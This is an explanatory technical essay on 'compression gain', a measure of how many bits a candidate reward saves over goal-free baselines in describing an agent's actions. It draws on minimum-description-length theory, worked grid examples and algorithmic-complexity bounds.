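# How much a candidate reward compresses an agent's actions, compared with goal-free models

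## Describing behaviour with and without a goal

Compression gain measures how well a goal accounts for what an agent did. It applies to any record of choices, such as a robot's moves across a grid, a chess player's moves or a driver's turns at junctions. An observer who wants to describe such a record briefly can name a goal, work out what an agent with that goal would do, and list the places where the record differs. The observer can also leave goals out and use a simpler regularity, such as how often the agent turned left. Compression gain is the number of bits the first description saves over the second, so it depends on which goal-free description is used for comparison.

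The measure is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a goal from observed behaviour. Such work usually assumes that a goal exists and tries to identify it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask instead to what extent a system can be seen as pursuing a goal at all. Compression gain is one way to quantify this.

The motive for this comparison comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. For Dennett, any system that this strategy predicts reliably is a real believer. His examples include people, chess computers and, in a more modest sense, thermostats. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991)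 argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than listing it piece by piece. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If it shows five black bars with a few stray dots, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the strays takes far fewer bits. Applied to goals, this criterion means that the intentional stance is worth taking towards a system only where it compresses the system's behaviour.

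### Code length

Probabilities and codes are interchangeable, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. If a sender and a receiver share a model that gives every possible record a probability, they can use a code in which a record with probability p takes −log2 p bits, rounded up. Conversely, every decodable code corresponds to some assignment of probabilities. The code length of a record is −log2 p without the rounding. An action takes 2 bits if the model gave it probability 1/4, 1 bit if the probability was 1/2, and no bits if it was 1. Because the probabilities of successive actions multiply, their code lengths add. A model that predicts the actions better, by giving them a higher probability, therefore gives the record a shorter code.

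An action can have a code length that includes a fraction of a bit, because rounding happens once for the whole record, not once per action. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that arithmetic coding, a standard way to turn a sequence of predictions into one long codeword, comes close to the ideal length. In practice nobody builds the code, because only its length matters. Many papers use natural logarithms and report lengths in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so dividing a score in nats by 0.693 gives bits.

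Code lengths are meaningful only if sender and receiver agree on the code before they see the record. Grünwald points out that anyone who has already seen the sequence can design a code that represents it as the single digit 1. If the code is fixed beforehand, the chance that it shortens a run of fair coin tosses by more than k bits is below 2^−k, which for 20 bits is less than one in a million.

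### From a reward to predicted actions

The usual setting for discussing goals is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. In a maze, the states are squares and the actions are steps in four directions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward assigns a number to states or moves, and an agent with that reward tries to collect as much of it as possible over time. Naming a goal means specifying a reward, which can be very brief. *Goals and short descriptions* gives the example of a maze in which the reward only has to pick out the exit square, so the same definition also works in larger mazes.

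To predict actions from a reward, an observer also needs a planner, which turns the reward and a model of the environment into action probabilities. The planner has to work out which actions best serve the goal from each state. It also has to give inferior actions some probability, because if it gave them none, encoding the agent's first mistake would take infinitely many bits.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses an epsilon-greedy policy. The agent picks uniformly among the best actions with probability 1 − epsilon, and uniformly among the others with probability epsilon. The textbook version spreads epsilon over all the actions, including the best ones. Orseau and colleagues changed this because their version makes it easy to average over all values of epsilon. The policy treats all mistakes as equally likely, so a step off a cliff takes no more bits to encode than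 a short detour.

MacDermott and colleagues use a soft-optimal policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(beta × Q), where Q is the value of the action and beta sets how sharply the agent prefers better actions. The planner computes Q backwards from the last step, using a smoothed maximum over the values of all next actions instead of the value of the best one. At beta = 0 the policy is random, and as beta grows it approaches optimal behaviour. They prove that for any average reward an agent could attain, exactly one policy attains it while being otherwise as random as possible, and that this policy is soft-optimal. Using it therefore adds as few assumptions as possible beyond a goal and a degree of competence.

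The paper's smallest example is a mouse that finds cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The reward is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting beta is ln 2, which gives the correct move a probability of 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's move is then −0.50 nats, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the goal improves prediction by 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, per decision. The improvement is 0.69 nats, or one bit, for a mouse that always moves towards the cheese, and the same for one that always moves away from it, because beta can be negative. These figures are averages over the mouse's long-run behaviour. Unlike a compression gain, they don't subtract the bits needed to state the goal and beta.

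### Codes that mention no goal

The simplest goal-free baseline is the random-policy code, which gives every available action the same probability. With four actions, it uses 2 bits per step whatever the agent does. It has no parameters to encode and captures no regularity in the agent's actions.

An n-gram model predicts the next action from the last few actions. Grünwald describes the same model as a Markov chain. Each possible recent history is a context, and each context has its own frequencies for the next action. With four actions and a memory of two steps, there are 16 contexts. With no memory, the model is a single set of frequencies, so the code for "up" is short if the agent mostly goes up. A variant replaces some of the past actions with past observations, such as whether the agent has a wall in front of it.

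Generic compressors such as gzip replace repeated stretches of data with pointers to earlier copies. They were built for files and do not use information about states or maps. They are useful for long records, but for short ones, fixed overhead makes up most of the output. The gzip format adds at least 18 bytes, or 144 bits.

Behavioural cloning is a stronger goal-free competitor because it uses the state. It fits a model that predicts the agent's action from the current state, using ordinary supervised learning and no reward. The simplest version is an action table, which keeps separate action frequencies for each state. More complex versions use neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one state to similar ones. Behavioural cloning can represent any policy that depends only on the state, including every policy a planner could produce. However, it has to learn the policy from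 the agent's recorded behaviour, whereas a planner derives it from the reward.

### The definition

For a candidate reward r and a goal-free baseline B, the compression gain is

gain(r, B) = L_B(actions | states) − [L(r) + L(planner settings) + L(actions | states, r)]

where L stands for code length. The baseline's own parameters are part of L_B. The bracket is the goal code: the bits that name the reward, the bits for epsilon or beta, and the bits for the actions once the receiver knows what to expect. A positive gain means that the goal more than pays for its own description. Under a negative gain the record is shorter without it.

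The bar before "states" marks side information, which the sender and receiver both have, so neither code length includes it. This is common practice in supervised learning. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sender, Alice, who transmits labels to a receiver, Bob, who already has the inputs. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar choice for recorded behaviour and models the actions given the states, not the whole trajectory. For behaviour, the states have to be revealed one at a time. Bob learns where the agent is, decodes the action, and only then learns where it led. If he knew the entire sequence of states on a map where every move succeeds, he could work out every action from it, and every code length would be zero. The map is also side information, although it mainly helps the goal code, and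 whether this is fair to the baseline depends on conditions that need separate treatment.

The term L(r) is needed because every policy is optimal for some reward, if only one that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it did. Without L(r), a goal could always be found that fits. Dennett meets the same difficulty with the dot pictures. A system that names each picture needs a name for every picture that could have occurred, so the names are as long as the pictures, even though sending "F" looks far shorter than sending 900 bits. Similarly, the number of bits needed to specify a goal depends on the list it comes from. Picking one of 16 equally weighted goals takes 4 bits. Picking from a list with a separate goal for each of the 4^20 possible sequences of twenty moves takes 40 bits, as many as the random-policy code needs for the moves themselves.

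A gain therefore depends on the record, the list of goals and the baseline, not on the agent alone. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A gain reported with its baseline and list of goals is a more modest measure, which anyone can recompute from the same record.

### Three ways to charge for parameters

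Both sides of the subtraction contain adjustable parameters: epsilon or beta in the planner, frequencies in a table, weights in a network. Fitting these to the record without counting them would favour the model with the most parameters. Jiang and colleagues, who study how to split recorded behaviour into reusable skills, give an example. A model that stores each trajectory as a separate skill reproduces the data perfectly but is of little use for a new task.

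The two-part code is the most literal remedy. The sender transmits the parameters, then the data encoded under them, and chooses the parameters that minimise the total length. Since a real number can have infinitely many digits, the sender has to round each parameter, and the total length depends on the precision chosen. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) calls the approach intuitive but suboptimal and ambiguous for this reason. The problem is slight for a single epsilon, but Yang and colleagues regard designing such a code for a network with millions of weights as a serious obstacle.

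A mixture code averages the probability of the record over every possible parameter setting, using weights that sender and receiver agree on in advance, so it doesn't need to transmit the parameters. The code length is −log2 of that average, so settings that fit the record badly lengthen the code by lowering the average. If the settings come from a list, the mixture is never longer than a two-part code with the same list and weights, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. Orseau and colleagues average over epsilon in this way, weighting all values from 0 to 1 equally, and they also average over the candidate goals instead of naming one.

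The prequential code, short for "predictive sequential", counts a model's learning as part of the code length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits it to Dawid and Rissanen and describes the procedure. The sender encodes the first item with the untrained model, updates the model on that item, encodes the next item with the updated model, and continues to the end. The receiver has the same learning procedure and has decoded the same items, so it can make every update itself. A model with much to learn predicts the early items poorly, so they take more bits to encode. The code is practical for neural networks, which can retrain after each block of data instead of each item.

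When a model consists only of action frequencies, the mixture and prequential codes give the same length. With four actions, averaging over all possible frequencies with equal weight is the same as giving the next action the probability (times seen so far + 1)/(actions so far + 4). If the first two actions are both "up", the first takes 2 bits and the second takes log2(5/2), or about 1.3 bits.

### A twenty-step route

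Suppose an agent on a grid makes 20 moves, each from a different square. Four moves are possible from every square. The observer has a list of 16 candidate goals, each a square the agent might be heading for. For one of these goals, every step has a single best move, and the agent makes it 19 times out of 20. In total, the agent moves up ten times and to the right ten times.

The random-policy code takes 20 × 2 = 40 bits.

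A model based on action frequencies gives a shorter code, since the agent never moves down or left. With equal weight on all possible frequencies, the formula that Orseau and colleagues use for each context of their goal-free model gives the record a probability of 3! × 10! × 10!/23!, or a code length of about 28.3 bits. Of these, 10.8 bits specify how many of the 20 moves go in each of the four directions, out of 1,771 possibilities, and 17.5 bits specify the order of the ten ups and ten rights, out of 184,756.

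The action table needs 40 bits, the same as using no model. It keeps separate frequencies for each square, and the agent chose only once on each, so the table has no earlier data for any decision and gives each move a probability of 1/4.

The goal code uses 4 bits to name one of the 16 goals. With epsilon averaged out, the actions take another log2 21 + log2 20 + log2 3 bits, or about 10.3, for a total of about 14.3 bits. The three terms describe the exceptions to the pattern by encoding the number of errors (0 to 20, so 21 possibilities), which of the 20 steps had the one error, and which of the three wrong moves it was. Prequential coding, in which the model starts by giving the best move a probability of 1/2 and raises it with each success, gives the same total whether the error comes early or late. A two-part code that rounded epsilon to the nearest 0.05 and sent it explicitly would need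 about 15.7 bits, so the choice of code changes the total by only about 1.4 bits in this example.

| Goal-free baseline | Its code length | Goal code | Compression gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-policy code | 40.0 bits | 14.3 bits | 25.7 bits |
| Action frequencies | 28.3 bits | 14.3 bits | 14.0 bits |
| Action table | 40.0 bits | 14.3 bits | 25.7 bits |

The gain for the same behaviour thus depends on the baseline. The gain of about 26 bits over the random-policy code is good evidence that the moves were not random. Twenty random moves are equivalent to 40 coin tosses, and by Grünwald's bound a code fixed in advance would save that much on fewer than one such record in 50 million. But a random policy is an easy baseline to beat, and the gain falls to about 14 bits when the baseline can take into account that the agent only ever goes up or right. The gain over the action table is also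 about 26 bits, because a table cannot learn from states visited only once.

The gain can fall below 14 bits if the goal-free model takes account of the order of moves, which the frequencies ignore. If the agent went up ten times and then right ten times, an n-gram model that conditions on the previous move needs about 21.3 bits, and the gain falls to 7. If the agent alternated up and right throughout, the model needs 17.9 bits, and the gain is less than 4.

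## Choosing a fair goal-free baseline

For the twenty-step route that alternated between up and right, the gain ranged from less than 4 bits to 26, depending on the baseline. So a large gain can mean that the goal explains the behaviour well, or only that the baseline was poor. To tell which, a reader needs to know what information the baseline could use, what its code length includes, and whether the goal code had an advantage that the baseline lacked.

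### Seven baselines

The table lists the common baselines roughly in order of how well they predict given plenty of data. On a short record the order can reverse, because the stronger models have more to learn.

| Baseline | Information available | What its code length includes | What a positive gain shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-policy code | The legal actions | Only the actions | The actions follow a pattern that the goal partly captures | Whether a simple habit would do as well |
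| Action frequencies | Counts of earlier actions | Learning one set of frequencies | The goal explains more than a fixed preference for some actions | Repetition and rhythm |
| N-gram model or context-tree mixture | The last few actions or observations | Learning frequencies for every context | The goal explains more than short-term habits | Reactions to anything outside the memory |
| Lempel-Ziv compressor | The earlier action string | Pointers, unmatched actions and file overhead | The goal explains more than repeated sequences | Anything that depends on the state |
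| Action table | The current state | Learning frequencies for every state visited | The goal predicts actions in states the agent has seldom visited | Whether a simpler rule about states would too |
| Neural behavioural cloning | The current state and its features | Poor predictions while the network learns | The goal predicts well from less data than the network needs | Whether another network would learn faster |
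| Clone pretrained on other agents | The current state and other agents' records | Errors on this agent, plus the weights unless both sides already have them | The goal captures something particular to this agent | Whether the clone trained on suitable agents |

An n-gram model needs a fixed memory length, and the observer rarely knows the right one. With four actions, a memory of five steps already gives 1,024 contexts, most of which never occur in a short record. A context-tree mixture averages over memories of different lengths, including some that reach further back after one action than after another. The averaging adds about one bit to the code length for each point where the memory could branch. The mixture therefore adds few bits when a short memory is enough, and it can still use a longer one if the record supports it.

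A goal-free model can be strengthened by changing how it summarizes past actions, as well as by lengthening its memory. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, asked people online to write strings of eight coin flips that would pass as random, then predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. Their best predictor was a lookup table with a row for each of the 128 possible sequences of seven flips. A table based on the last four flips achieved 36% of its improvement over a 50–50 guess. One based on the number of heads in the first seven flips achieved 59%, with half as many rows. A goal that beats an n-gram model may therefore still lose to a smaller model that summarizes the same past differently.

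Researchers currently use action tables to describe agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) estimates the policy of language-model agents on each grid from the relative frequency of their actions across all recorded trajectories. It then measures how far this policy is from the optimal one, and finds that accuracy falls as grids get larger and have more obstacles. If the same table were used as a baseline for compression gain, its code length would have to include the bits needed to learn the frequencies, which the paper's comparison does not need to count.

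*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a survey by Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), separates methods that copy behaviour directly from methods that recover the objective behind it. This matches the division between behavioural cloning and the goal code. An early success of the first kind was ALVINN, a 1988 driving system from Carnegie Mellon University. It used a small neural network that learned to turn images into driving actions, and it drove across North America. A model that contains no reward can therefore produce competent behaviour, which makes neural cloning a serious competitor to the goal code.

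### Why file compressors mislead on short records

Without compression, 100 actions with four options each take 200 bits, or 25 bytes. *GZIP file format specification version 4.3* (Deutsch, 1996) defines a ten-byte header and an eight-byte trailer, which holds a checksum and the original length. To break even, gzip would have to fit all 100 actions into the remaining 7 bytes, at 0.56 bits per action instead of 2. In an example on blog.8-p.info (2020), gzip turns an empty file named "hello" into 26 bytes because it also stores the name. That file contains no actions, yet it is one byte longer than the 100 uncompressed actions.

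This overhead lengthens the baseline's code and so inflates the gain. Suppose an agent moves at random for 100 steps, and 25 of its moves happen to be the best ones for some goal on a list of 16. The goal code needs about 207 bits, 7 more than the random-policy code. For random moves like these, gzip needs about 344 bits (43 bytes) at best. Compared with gzip, the goal therefore appears to gain 137 bits, even though the agent has no goal.

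The way an observer stores the record can make compression look better than it is. If 100 actions are stored as one-byte letters, the file takes 100 bytes, and an output of 50 bytes looks like compression by half. But at 2 bits each, the uncompressed actions take only 25 bytes, half the length of that output.

*Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) calls lossless compressors unsuitable for strings of fewer than a few hundred symbols, because their output is unstable in length and often longer than the string. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) puts the threshold for one Lempel-Ziv variant at 1,000 bits, or 500 actions with four options each. An observer can cancel the fixed overhead by measuring only how much the output grows when an action is added. But file lengths come in whole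 bytes, so a 2-bit action typically adds either nothing or at least 8 bits. A context-tree mixture is better for short records because its code length is computed directly from its probabilities.

### Equal side information

The goal code predicts each action from the current state. If the baseline compressor receives only the action string, the goal code may compress better solely because it has access to the state.

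Suppose a robot turns right on red tiles and left on blue ones, and crosses 50 of each in random order. A string compressor that doesn't see the colours needs about 100 bits to encode the turns, because they look like 100 coin flips. A goal code whose reward favours the correct turn on each colour needs about 11 bits, of which 4 identify the reward among 16 candidates and 6.7 cover an error rate that turns out to be zero. The goal code therefore saves 89 bits over the string compressor. But a goal-free table with one row for each colour needs only 11.3 bits, so the goal code saves less than one bit over the table, and nearly all of the 89 bits came from access to the colours.

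*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) criticises action-only predictors for the same reason. Its method trains simulated robots to act predictably, using a predictor that takes the previous action, the current state and the next state. That works as a training signal, but as a baseline it would be unfair to the goal code, because the next state can reveal the action. Both codes should have access to everything up to and including the current state, and nothing later.

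### Equal charging for parameters

A neural baseline looks much stronger than it is if the size of its weights isn't counted. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia text with several language models and standard compressors. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduced the text to 8.9% of its size, and gzip reduced it to 32.3%. When they added the weights at two bytes each, Llama 2's total rose to 1,408.9%, while gzip's stayed the same because the program is only a few kilobytes. A goal code whose reward is a neural network also looks too strong if its weights aren't counted.

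Sending every weight is fair but rules out almost any network. ALVINN had 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, so it had 4,950 connections, whose weights take 158,400 bits at 32 bits each. Encoding a uniform choice among 30 outputs takes 4.9 bits, so even a network that predicted every decision perfectly would save bits only if the record held more than 32,000 decisions.

Prequential coding avoids this by charging for the network's mistakes while it learns instead of for its weights. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied it to the labels of images, with the images themselves as side information. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on the network's architecture, its training procedure and a random seed. The sender encodes the first block of labels uniformly and each later block with a network trained on all the earlier ones. The total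 is

L = t₁ log2 K + Σₛ −log2 p(labels in block s | images, weights learned from earlier blocks)

where K is the number of classes and t₁ is the size of the first block. For behaviour, states take the place of images and actions take the place of labels.

Blier and Ollivier compared this code with others on 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10), each in ten classes.

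| Code for the labels | MNIST, thousands of bits | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational, with weights at limited precision | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

How the bits are counted can thus determine whether a neural clone is the worst baseline or the best. Prequential coding is weak on short records, however. After 1,000 examples, the best CIFAR-10 network used fewer bits than the uniform code to encode new labels, but its total code length remained longer until 5,000 examples. Blier and Ollivier reduce this early loss with a code that can switch between models as the data accumulate. For compression gain, an observer can also mix all seven baselines with equal weight, which gives a code at most log2 7, or 2.8 bits, longer than that of the best baseline.

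Researchers also use the prequential code to estimate how much information a trained network contains. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between the learning curve and its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same estimate but calls it crude and not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* has since proved that the prequential regret, the extra bits spent while learning, is an upper bound on one form of description length for the weights. Compression gain doesn't depend on whether the estimate is sound, because it is calculated only from total code lengths.

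### Equal training data

A clone can learn from the agent's own record or from other agents' records, and the choice changes what the gain means. Suppose a clone has trained on a thousand earlier agents in the same grid, half of which headed for one particular square. It will predict a new agent's moves towards that square very well, so a gain near zero would show that the agent's goal is common, not that the agent has no goal. To keep the comparison fair, the goal code should have the same records. It could use them to give that square a probability of 1/2, which would shorten the square's description from 4 bits to 1.

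Pretraining can also make a baseline worse. Delétang and colleagues trained small networks on Wikipedia text alone. The largest, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed a gigabyte of text to 17% of its original size but expanded images to 216% and speech to 228%. A clone trained on the wrong agents could compress actions less well than a random policy, so beating it would be weak evidence for a candidate reward.

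The reward and the goal-free model must also be fitted to the same amount of data from the agent. In the coin-flip study, the lookup table had a squared error of 0.2441 when Fudenberg and colleagues used all the strings. When they used a fifth of them, its error was 0.2504, slightly worse than the 0.25 of a 50–50 guess. If an observer fitted a reward to a whole record and a clone to a fifth of it, the difference between their results would mostly reflect the unequal amounts of data. Using prequential coding for both prevents this mismatch, because each prediction is then based on the same past data.

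### Equal treatment of the map and planner

Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the environment as given. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the observer has the demonstrations, knows how actions lead to new states, and lacks only the reward. A goal code built this way uses knowledge of the environment without counting the bits needed to describe it.

An agent wanders at random through corridors where two of the four moves are open at each step, and it never walks into a wall. A baseline that doesn't account for walls needs 200 bits to encode 100 steps. A goal code that uses the map assigns probability only to open moves. If half of the agent's moves happen to lead towards a goal on a list of 16, this code needs about 107 bits. The 93-bit gain comes from the information about walls. When the baseline is also restricted to open moves, it needs 100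 bits, and the gain is −7.

The alternative is to include the map in the goal code's length. On a 20-by-20 grid where any square may be a wall, the map takes up to 400 bits, which would cancel any saving on the twenty-step route. The added length matters less when many records share one map, since the map is counted only once. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) takes a middle course by estimating the reward and the environment's rules together from the demonstrations. In a prequential version of this method, the goal code would be longer because its predictions would be poor until the map was learned.

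The planner and the script that trains a clone are both programs, and Delétang and colleagues point out that a full prequential code length includes the training script. A few kilobytes are tens of thousands of bits, so for short records it makes more sense to share both programs in advance. The planner may still do far more computation than an n-gram model, which is a reason to consider limits on computation. The baseline can also be given more of the map, but not features that reveal the goal, such as the distance to the target.

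### Agents trained to act compressibly

Even under fair conditions, two agents that do equally well at a task can have very different gains. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, trained agents to earn reward through action sequences that are easy to compress. They started from soft actor-critic, or SAC, a standard learning algorithm that also encourages some randomness, and changed the reward to

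new reward = task reward − α [log π(action | state) − log φ(action | earlier actions)]

Here π is the agent's policy, φ is a model that predicts the next action from earlier ones without using the state, and α sets the weight of the extra term. The agent therefore gets more reward when a goal-free model can predict its actions. In one version, φ was a neural network trained alongside the agent. In the other, the compressor LZ4 replaced it, and the agent lost reward in proportion to how much each new action lengthened the compressed string.

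They tested both versions on eight simulated control tasks, such as walking, running and swimming, with a million steps of training and five random seeds. The LZ4 agent learned faster than ordinary SAC on most tasks and matched it on the rest. The agent with the learned model earned about 75% as much reward as the LZ4 agent on the hopping, running and walking bodies, but it had the highest reward per bit of information in its actions on five of the eight tasks, compared with two for the LZ4 agent and one for SAC. For some joints, the agent with the learned model sent the same value throughout an episode.

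Saanum and colleagues also used the goal-free sequence models to control the agents. They let each agent choose its first 15 actions, then generated the rest from the model without using the state. On the running and walking tasks, actions generated from LZ4 earned more reward than actions from models with no memory.

Saanum and colleagues did not calculate compression gains, but the twenty-step route shows how regular movement would affect them. Any order of ten ups and ten rights reaches the same square in the same number of moves, so the reward and the goal code are identical. The gain is about 14 bits if the order is irregular and less than 4 if the agent alternates. An agent that pursues its goal perfectly well may therefore show only a small gain over a generic compressor because it moves in a regular pattern. Training can lower the gain by making movement more regular, without making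 the agent worse at its task.

The effect on reward varied. When the agents worked from camera images, the LZ4 version scored 635 on walking, compared with 609 for SAC, but 307 on running, compared with 396 for SAC. Because the actions were continuous numbers, the compressor's usefulness also depended on rounding. Two decimal places worked best. With much coarser rounding all sequences looked alike, and with much finer rounding none could be compressed. An observer who uses such a compressor as a baseline can therefore change the gain just by changing the number of digits recorded.

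### The gain as a share of what is predictable

A gain in bits is hard to compare across records, because some behaviour is noisier than other behaviour. Fudenberg and colleagues note that 55% accuracy is strikingly good for the direction of a stock price and very poor for the motion of a planet. Their remedy is a ratio they call completeness:

completeness = (error of naive rule − error of theory) / (error of naive rule − error of best predictor)

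A theory scores 0 if it does no better than the naive rule and 1 if it matches the best possible prediction from the same information. The best prediction was estimated with lookup tables, the counterpart of an action table.

| What the theory predicts | Naive error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value people put on lotteries | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
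| First moves in games with no clearly inferior action | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First moves in games where one action stands out | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| The last of eight invented coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Cumulative prospect theory predicts lottery choices with a large error, but hardly any of that error is avoidable without more information about the people choosing. The theory of coin flips barely improves on guessing, but its improvement is a seventh of the most that any model could achieve from the earlier flips.

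For compression gain, the equivalent of completeness is the bits the goal code saves over the random-policy code, divided by the bits the best goal-free baseline saves over it. On the alternating route, the goal code saves 25.7 bits and the n-gram model saves 22.1, a share of 116%. The share can exceed 100% because the baseline needs extra bits while it is learning. This happens exactly when the goal has a positive gain over the best baseline. Completeness cannot exceed 100% if the lookup table has enough data, because no rule based on the same information can beat the table.

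The ratio still depends on the data and the naive rule. The same theory of games scored 68% on one set of games and 97% on another. A weaker naive rule raises the score, as Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge for their lottery result. A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports completeness alongside a measure of how much a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead scores a theory over a whole distribution of parameter settings, which lowers the score if many of them fit badly. Compression gain already corrects for this flexibility, because the length of the goal code includes the description of its reward and settings.

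### Whose choice is the baseline?

An observer has to choose the baselines, the list of goals and the side information. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes from problems of this kind that a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. One of its examples is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every strategy is then equally good, so random wandering is indistinguishable from pursuit of the goal. Compression gain handles this case well. A soft-optimal planner gives every move the same probability, and naming the goal takes extra bits, so the gain over the random-policy code is slightly negative. Compression gain works less well for another of the paper's examples, the difference between wanting to win a tennis match and wanting to win it by a certain margin. If both goals predict the same shots, their gains differ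 only because of the lengths of their names, which depend on the observer's list.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that any judgement about agency depends on prior commitments, such as where the system ends and its environment begins, and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of 20 degrees.

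The thermostat example shows why it helps to report several baselines. Suppose the thermostat has two settings and makes the same choice 100 times. The random-policy code needs 100 bits. A code that specifies the goal "20 degrees" from a list of 16 goals needs about 11, a gain of 89 bits. A model of action frequencies needs only 6.7 bits, so the goal code's gain over it is −4. Reporting both gains makes it clear that the goal adds nothing beyond the fact that the output never changes.

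The choice of what to record is harder to handle this way. In experiments by Saanum and colleagues, the agent repeated each chosen action four times on some tasks, so an episode of 1,000 steps contained only 250 decisions. If there were four possible actions, the random-policy code would need 2,000 bits to encode the steps but only 500 to encode the decisions. Both records describe the same behaviour, so the observer must choose which one to encode.

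Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose among such frames, but they suggest comparing different principles, including predictive power. Code length measures predictive power, and two observers who disagree about the right baseline can each calculate the gain against the other's. If the goal beats every baseline that either proposes, their disagreement no longer affects the conclusion. Someone may still propose a stronger baseline, and if any program is allowed as a baseline, it could contain the planner itself.

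## Algorithmic theory: why an unrestricted baseline removes the gain

If the baseline can be any program, the compression gain of the best reward over the best program stays between two constants, however long the record gets. This is because every policy is optimal for some reward that takes about as many bits as the policy, and because a reward and a planner together make up a program that takes only a fixed number of bits more than the reward.

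In this argument, length means Kolmogorov complexity, K, the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs an object. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a program can include a translator from one language to another. No procedure can calculate K for every object, so K is useful for proofs about codes but not for scoring records.

### A reward for every policy

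Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives a recipe that makes any policy optimal:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The history h is everything the agent has seen and done. The policy earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less. U is a copying reward because it rewards only following the policy. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A". Neither seems to want anything, yet each perfectly maximises its copying reward. Shah was answering the argument that very intelligent systems must have goals because they will look like maximisers of expected utility. Every system maximises some utility function, so looking like a maximiser doesn't by itself show that a system has a goal.

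An agent's beliefs can have the same effect. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, points out that an agent might believe that any departure from its policy leads to a terrible outcome. The policy is then optimal even if the reward is simple. If the beliefs are chosen as part of the goal code, the code must therefore include the bits that describe them. This problem doesn't arise if the map is side information, because the beliefs are then fixed in advance.

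Counting the length of the reward removes Shah's trick, because the copying reward contains the whole policy. A short program can recover the policy from the reward by checking which action gets reward 1 after each history, and another can build the reward from the policy with a single comparison. K(U) and K(policy) therefore differ by at most a constant.

However, the baseline removes the gain only if it can also list a policy. Suppose an agent follows a fixed, randomly chosen move on each of 100 squares, with four moves available. Picking its copying reward from a list of all such rewards takes 200 bits. If the agent visits each square ten times and never departs from the policy, the random-policy code takes 2,000 bits and the goal code takes 210, including 10 for the number of errors. The action table takes 816 bits because it has to learn the move frequencies on every square. But a goal-free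 program that lists the 100 moves and encodes errors the same way also takes 210 bits, so the copying reward gains nothing over it.

Shah makes the related point that an explicitly represented utility function has to be fairly simple, and that simple utility functions are more likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour. The length of the reward in bits quantifies this informal notion of simplicity.

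### A program for every goal

The upper limit on the gain follows from turning a goal code into a baseline. Take any goal code, with its reward r and its planner settings. Write a program that contains the planner, the reward and the settings. Given the map and the current state, this program calculates the same action probabilities as the goal code, so the actions take the same number of bits. The program is longer than the description of the reward and settings only by c, the length of the planner and the few instructions that join the parts. Hence

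L_any(actions | states) ≤ L(r) + L(planner settings) + L(actions | states, r) + c

where L_any is the code length under the best program. Subtracting the goal code from both sides gives gain ≤ c. The constant c does not depend on the reward, the record or the size of the map.

To exclude planning from the baseline, an observer has to restrict the baseline to programs that cannot plan, such as n-gram models, or limit its computation. Banning rewards would not be enough, because nothing in a program marks one of its numbers as a reward, and a programmer can rewrite the same calculation so that no separate reward appears.

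Kosoy states the result in terms of policies. For a utility function U and a prior ζ (the agent's initial beliefs about its environment), the phrase "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is itself a description of the policy, with length K(U) + K(ζ) + O(1), where O(1) is a constant. An optimal policy therefore cannot be much more complex than its goal and beliefs together.

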